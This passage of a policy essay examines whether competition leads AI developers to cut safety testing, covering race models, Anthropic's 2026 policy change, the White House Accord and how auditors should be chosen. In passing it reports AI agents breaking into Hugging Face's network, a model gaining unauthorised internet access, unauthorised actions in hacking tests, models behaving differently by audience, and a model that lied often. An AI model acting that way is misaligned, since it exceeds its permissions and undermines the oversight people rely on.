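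The example assumes that a company gains by cutting testing short while its rival tests fully. If a faulty launch hurt the company's reputation so badly that this brought only 5, it would do better to test when it expected its rival to test. If it expected the rival to cut testing short, it would still do the same, because that brings 3 instead of 2.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

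The teams also differ from pure profit-seekers in how much they mind losing, represented in the model as enmity, e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team lowers its safety until the extra risk cancels out the better chance of winning. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, n teams each choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. Safety falls as n rises because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often, but cutting precautions still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

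With e at 1 and μ at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions. In the model, if every team's capability is public, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over the second team. When e is 1, meaning that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, a leader ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions, while one ahead by 0.5 accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

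Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, more rivals can make the race safer. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. When μ and e are both low, the race can be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

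The results on information are a reason for care in publishing capability scores, which companies can use to judge how close their rivals are, but not an argument against outside checks of safeguards. Nobody in the model can verify a rival's precautions, so the teams cannot make the kind of agreement that Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a solution.

A newer model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), examines the speed of research instead of the level of precautions. It covers the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under the common rule. Audits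 like those in the White House Accord could improve safety, but would not slow the labs down, because each would still gain as much from speeding up.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their findings at once. This is compatible with the earlier model, because a lab can catch up by learning a rival's methods but not by learning only the rival's score. But Gan set the strength of competition to make the labs race at an assumed speed, so the model can show what follows if companies race but not whether they do.

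### Experiments and testimony

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired participants choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. An unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned them more right away, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

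The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, the rival's behaviour was the most reliable predictor. In the two fullest versions of that analysis, an unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose unsafely in the next round. The effect of falling behind was less certain than the paper's title suggests, since it was statistically significant in only one of those two versions.

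The setbacks in the experiment harmed only the participants, and a company's board has lawyers, investors and a reputation to consider. The experiment makes the race argument more believable as a claim about psychology, but it provides little evidence of how OpenAI or Google schedules a test.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who help decide what their companies build. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress in capabilities. Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

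Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Blaming competition is also convenient for any executive, because it makes a company's decisions look unavoidable. Still, employees of rival companies gave the same account, which is better evidence than one executive's essay. But they were describing pressure against slowing research, not against giving testers another week.

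### Clauses about rivals

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of them set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. Some also describe what happens if a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also left room to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

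Clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model rest on the same marginal-risk argument used to defend open-weight releases, but the company that wants to launch also decides how dangerous the rival's model is. If several companies have the same clause, one careless release or one mistaken judgement about a rival can loosen safeguards at all of them. The clauses would be safer if an outsider had to confirm that the rival's model was dangerous.

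### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to pause training if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment.

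Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

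Suppose Heron's maker adopted this policy while three companies, including itself, had equally capable models, and one of the other two had weak safeguards. The maker would have no lead and not all its competitors would be safe, so the policy would not commit it to delaying Heron. It would still have to implement any safeguards it had promised to apply whatever its competitors did. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Independent testing of all the companies would provide some of that information.

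Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing it. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, since models passed the quick tests for biological risk but longer laboratory trials remained inconclusive. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it conceded that this had not yet happened.

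Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to market incentives, Attack of the Fanboy reports.

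These accounts are compatible. Biological risk would be difficult to measure with or without competition, because the difficulty is scientific. But competition made the problem harder to handle. A company without rivals could wait for the laboratory trials, whereas Anthropic said that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

The old commitment to pause may also have distorted testing. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous pause while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If the pressure was real, removing the commitment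 made an honest test result less damaging to the company, but also less likely to lead to a pause.

The new version also introduced regular risk reports and, in certain circumstances, outside review of them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. A company can do that without a policy, so the clarification doesn't restore any of what the old commitment provided.

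### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic launched its share offering, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. It also says the company used safety branding to appeal to investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests.

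*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center specifically cited the commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and prominent advocates of faster AI development. Six days later there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

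The critics are right that Anthropic weakened its pledge about pausing, but it is unfair to say the company did so "quietly", because it published the new policy with a long explanation. Some of the critics have ties to competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, has advised xAI, and one of xAI's co-founders is among the signatories. Both policies are public, however, so readers can check the charge without trusting the signatories.

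Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after the safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among nine complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, conceded mistakes on some other points, and argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety outweighed Calvin's list. He also said that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

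If that is right, falling behind harms safety as well as profits, so the company has two reasons to avoid delay. The argument would be stronger if competitors copied Anthropic's restraint as readily as its written policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, but Anthropic was still not convinced that it could safely keep its own commitment to pause.

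### Alleged breaches

Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks companies' safety policies, describes three cases in which a company appears to have broken its own rules.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this should have triggered safeguards against a model that pursues goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged having no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

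Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode the same month. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had tested the mode further and judged it safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later and had a separate model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

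In the clearest case, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

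Gallagher attributes such failures to a competitive market in which companies write and judge their own rules. The cases show that a company may put a launch ahead of its rules, but none of the three companies mentioned a rival in its defence. OpenAI cited its reading of the text, Google cited its own tests, and xAI cited the model's purpose. Any of them might have hidden its real reason, but even a company without competitors would want to launch early to earn revenue sooner.

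Anthropic's lapses under its first policy had another cause, a fixed deadline that put pressure on testers. The company reported in October 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their methods. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

### When companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. Those organisations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic made the decision after its own testing, and there is no sign that an outside reviewer demanded it. Outside evidence supported the company's concern. CAISI later measured a much higher score on ExploitBench for the model than for those on general sale. An Epoch AI review of the public evidence also found a real jump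 in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Amodei counts the delay among the decisions that cost Anthropic money. Commercial interest may still have made the delay easier, because a restricted launch uses less computing power and advertises how strong a model is. Anthropic's staff had also been using Mythos Preview since February, so the company still got some value from it. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

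The Mythos Preview case is weaker evidence against the race argument than it first appears, because Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a team with a large lead will take more precautions. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay in roughly that situation. A company that held back a model while a competitor was about to overtake it would be a stronger counterexample.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's network about a month earlier, so the break-in probably contributed to the decision. Outside researchers also found that summer that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which may have been another reason.

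The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The trigger was a research model that had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Close competition gave OpenAI a strong reason to call the problem minor, but it stopped work for eleven days. It has since cut off live internet access during frontier training.

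Neither pause had an obvious commercial benefit beyond reducing the risk of another embarrassing and expensive break-in. Competition therefore does not always prevent a company from pausing, at least briefly and after something has gone wrong. But the pauses did not give outside testers more time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause, and Apollo Research still had only three days with it.

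### Competition and the other explanations

If competition is the main reason for short tests, companies should test for less time when a rival is close and longer when they are ahead. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits this, but it is one case. Nobody has compared testing times with the dates of rival launches across many models. That comparison would be difficult because companies rarely reveal when they first planned to launch.

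The cost of external testing would affect small developers most, and it explains little about companies that spend billions on computing. At those companies, the engineers who help outsiders connect their tests to the model have little time to spare. Competition makes their time more valuable, so limited resources and competition are hard to separate as explanations.

A company may shorten outside testing because it trusts its own tests, in which case it would still test thoroughly inside. Google's defence of Deep Think fits this explanation, as did OpenAI's claim in 2025 that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. A company that distrusts certain outside testers should drop those testers in particular. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI while METR tested the underlying model, and it paused some outside hacking tests after models took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's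 experiments. A rush to launch would not explain why one tester got access and another did not.

The argument that competition is responsible is therefore strongest for written commitments, where Anthropic named competition as a cause. The argument is weaker for the length of individual tests and weakest for decisions about which outsiders to admit.

A rule that binds all the competitors would better show whether competition is the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU Code of Practice, which treats four weeks as appropriate for most outside evaluations, so neither should have to worry that the other will launch sooner by testing less. Apollo still had only three days with Astra, which suggests that a shared standard is not enough on its own. But the European Commission had been able to enforce the underlying law for only a month by then, and a company that expects no penalty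 for cutting testing short has the same incentives as before. If testing times stay short after the Commission has fined a company, competition will be a less convincing explanation.

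## Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

A developer can accept outside review and still shape the result, because it usually picks the reviewer, pays for the work, sets the scope and approves the report before publication. The White House Accord, the main American commitment to outside audits, leaves most of these decisions to the companies. The best evidence that who makes these decisions matters comes from India, where pollution auditors became far more truthful once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

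### Scope, payment and publication

Suppose Heron's maker hires a firm to check the model's safeguards against hacking, and the firm truthfully reports that they work. Customers then hear that Heron has passed an independent audit, although the auditor never asked about pathogens. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and doubts that a firm can judge controls objectively if it helped design them. Both problems are real, though Schellman sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

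OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the clearest public account of a developer's terms. The company offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but an assessor who wants to work on the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

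OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. In the contract excerpts it released, anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. This applies to each version separately, so launching a model ends confidentiality only for findings about the launched version. Findings about early versions or versions without refusals stay confidential, and testers learn the most about hidden abilities from those versions. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but by then the model is likely to be obsolete.

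In practice, OpenAI has approved critical findings for publication, including METR's account of gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. For gpt-oss, it also recorded which of the reviewers' suggestions it had rejected and why. But outsiders can see only the reports that OpenAI approved. They can't tell whether it blocked others, or whether a tester softened a sentence to get approval.

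Amodei offered more in September 2026, when he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko quotes two sceptics in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

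Chiodo goes too far, since a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. Edwards makes the better point that readers of a redacted report see only that something is missing, so they cannot check whether the company kept its promise. A third party with access to the full text could rule on disputed redactions instead.

Both also worry about auditors who work alongside staff. Chiodo describes them getting a badge and a desk, going to Friday drinks and finding it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. But he also says that auditors learn more from talking to people than from a million documents, so they would learn less if they were kept at a distance. Rotating the auditors would let them work inside the company without staying long enough to grow close to the staff.

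### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House's later statement names SpaceX as Musk's company. Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own models, did not sign, and the list includes no Chinese or European developer.

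The accord is two pages long and contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also ensures that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
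3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start" rather than all the companies would ever do.

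The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding. California could still enforce part of it indirectly. If a company wrote the audit into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, it would risk a state penalty for skipping the audit.

The companies agreed on dates only in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. The White House published the dates on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

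| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

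There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on time and receive the first report years later. The date for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the date for the minimum standards, so if the company asks the auditor to help write them, the auditor will later assess its own work.

The accord requires the auditor to be independent but, as Desai points out, does not define independence, say who is qualified or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. The commitment calls for an "auditor or evaluator", which could apparently be either an accounting firm that checks whether staff followed procedures or a group like METR that attacks the model itself.

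Under the commitments that Mascellino describes, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. The commitments don't give the auditor the right to publish the findings or require the company to do so. A company could therefore keep a damning report private and still meet its commitments if it fixed the problems, and only the company and its auditor would know whether it had fixed them.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor writes that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A firm that quotes for six months of work will struggle against one that offers a certificate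 in three weeks, at least when the buyer mainly wants the certificate.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has tested how much AI audits change when the developer chooses and pays the reviewer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) tested this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Each factory chose and paid the firm, and the state's pollution regulator received the report.

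The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed several things at once for the rest. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as judged by these repeat measurements.

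Under the old system, auditors clustered their readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

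The factories' emissions also fell under the new system, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which also faced the greatest risk from the regulator, since it could order a factory to close.

Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they belong together. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from Heron's maker and could keep the contract for four more years. If a critical report halves the chance of keeping it, honesty costs the auditor $4 million on average. Suppose also that the auditor would lose $20 million in other business if it were caught hiding the problem. Staying quiet is then more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%, which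 it probably is when the report is confidential.

Random assignment removes the $4 million reason to stay quiet, because the auditor's future work no longer depends on pleasing this client. But an auditor on a fixed fee can still save money by doing little. If a careful audit costs $500,000 more than a careless one, being careful is worthwhile for the auditor only if a careless audit has at least a 2.5% chance of being caught, which repeat checks provide.

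### From factories to models

An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarati factory that does so, and its contracts are probably worth far more to the auditor. The remedy used in Gujarat is harder to apply to AI companies.

The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko. Two honest teams can also get different scores from the same model because they set up the test differently. Results may also depend on who is testing. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on whom they believed they were talking to, although the average effect was small. A repeat check would work better on factual claims than on a judgement that catastrophic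 risk is low. For example, it could establish whether a company ran a test listed in its framework or whether its monitoring covers every training run.

Reviewers are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and few organisations could assemble such a team. Many organisations that can test frontier models specialise, as Apollo Research does in deception and SecureBio in biology. If only one group is qualified for a particular test, choosing the reviewer at random would still select that group.

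A third difference is that the accord sends reports to the company's own board, whereas Gujarat's regulator read the audits and could punish factories. Even an honest auditor might therefore change less under the accord than the auditors in Gujarat did.

Some AI reviewers may be less tempted to misreport than a commercial pollution auditor. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models, and a nonprofit that depends on its reputation for candour has a lot to lose by slanting a report. But it still needs the company's permission to test. We therefore can't use the 80% figure from Gujarat to estimate how much a similar reform would improve AI audits. The Gujarat result does show that licensed professionals can misreport on a large scale when their clients choose and pay them, and that the same professionals can report much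 more accurately when that arrangement changes.

### The companies' case

Developers give three main reasons for choosing their own reviewers. They know which outsiders have the skill to test a new model. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, for example, it asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than rerun them, because few organisations outside the large laboratories had the equipment to repeat them. Developers also have to trust reviewers with secrets, including versions of a model that will answer any question about weapons. And a familiar reviewer can start without weeks of contracts and security checks.

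These are good reasons for excluding people who are unqualified or pose a security risk, but weaker ones for letting a company choose among the people who remain. An agency or professional body could approve a list of reviewers in advance, complete the security checks and sign standard contracts, so that a reviewer could begin within days no matter who chose them. The company could still object to a reviewer if it gave its reasons to someone outside the company.

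Confidentiality justifies letting a company remove dangerous details from a reviewer's report, but not letting it veto the conclusions. Fact-checking doesn't require a veto either, because a company that thinks the reviewer is wrong can publish a reply alongside the report.

### Random assignment, pooled funding and accreditation

Assigning reviewers at random prevents a favourable report from helping a reviewer win the next contract, but it needs a larger pool of reviewers than AI has now. If four qualified reviewers served six companies, each reviewer would have a one-in-four chance of drawing the same company again the following year. If two of the four had advised that company on its controls, only two would be eligible. For now, an outside body could appoint the best available reviewer and choose at random when several are equally suitable.

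Pooled funding would help sooner. Companies would pay into a common fund that pays the reviewers, so no reviewer would depend on one client for money. If the six signatories of the accord each contributed $10 million a year, the fund would have six times the budget of the American government's testing centre. Companies could set up the fund voluntarily, but they would collectively regain influence if they ran it, and they could stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent them from stopping. The United States already finances its regulator of accounting firms partly through a levy on listed companies.

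Accreditation is the easiest change, since companies could keep hiring and paying their own auditors. An accrediting body would set minimum qualifications for auditors, inspect their work and require them to disclose conflicts of interest. Desai favours this approach and cites a new American service that combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The FRONTIER Act would likewise license auditors and let each company hire its own.

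Accreditation keeps out incompetent firms but does little about incentives. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, was one of the largest licensed accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. A rule against selling advice to audit clients would remove the income from other services.

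### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, which avoids much of this. But they answer to politicians, which has become a serious concern in the United States. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to the White House. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

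In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, the centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

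The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to its new AI task force and a report Trump had commissioned on risks. In October, an unnamed White House official had told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

This explanation is plausible. CAISI takes part in testing models before release, and its findings are of little use if they reach decision-makers late. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so, but the centre no longer publishes its assessments, so the public would have little way to find out. By contrast, the US agency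 that crash-tests cars publishes its data.

The rules for the government's tests are also secret. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish its testing framework. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while smaller and open-source developers work without knowing the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

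A law could give CAISI a director with a fixed term, a budget that doesn't depend on the president's favour, and a duty to publish its findings after removing dangerous details. Even then, $10 million would not pay for a thorough review of every frontier model. The centre might do more good by repeating a random sample of private reviewers' tests, as engineers did in Gujarat. Private reviewers would then have a reason to be careful, and politicians would find it harder to hide a bad result that someone outside the government had already recorded.
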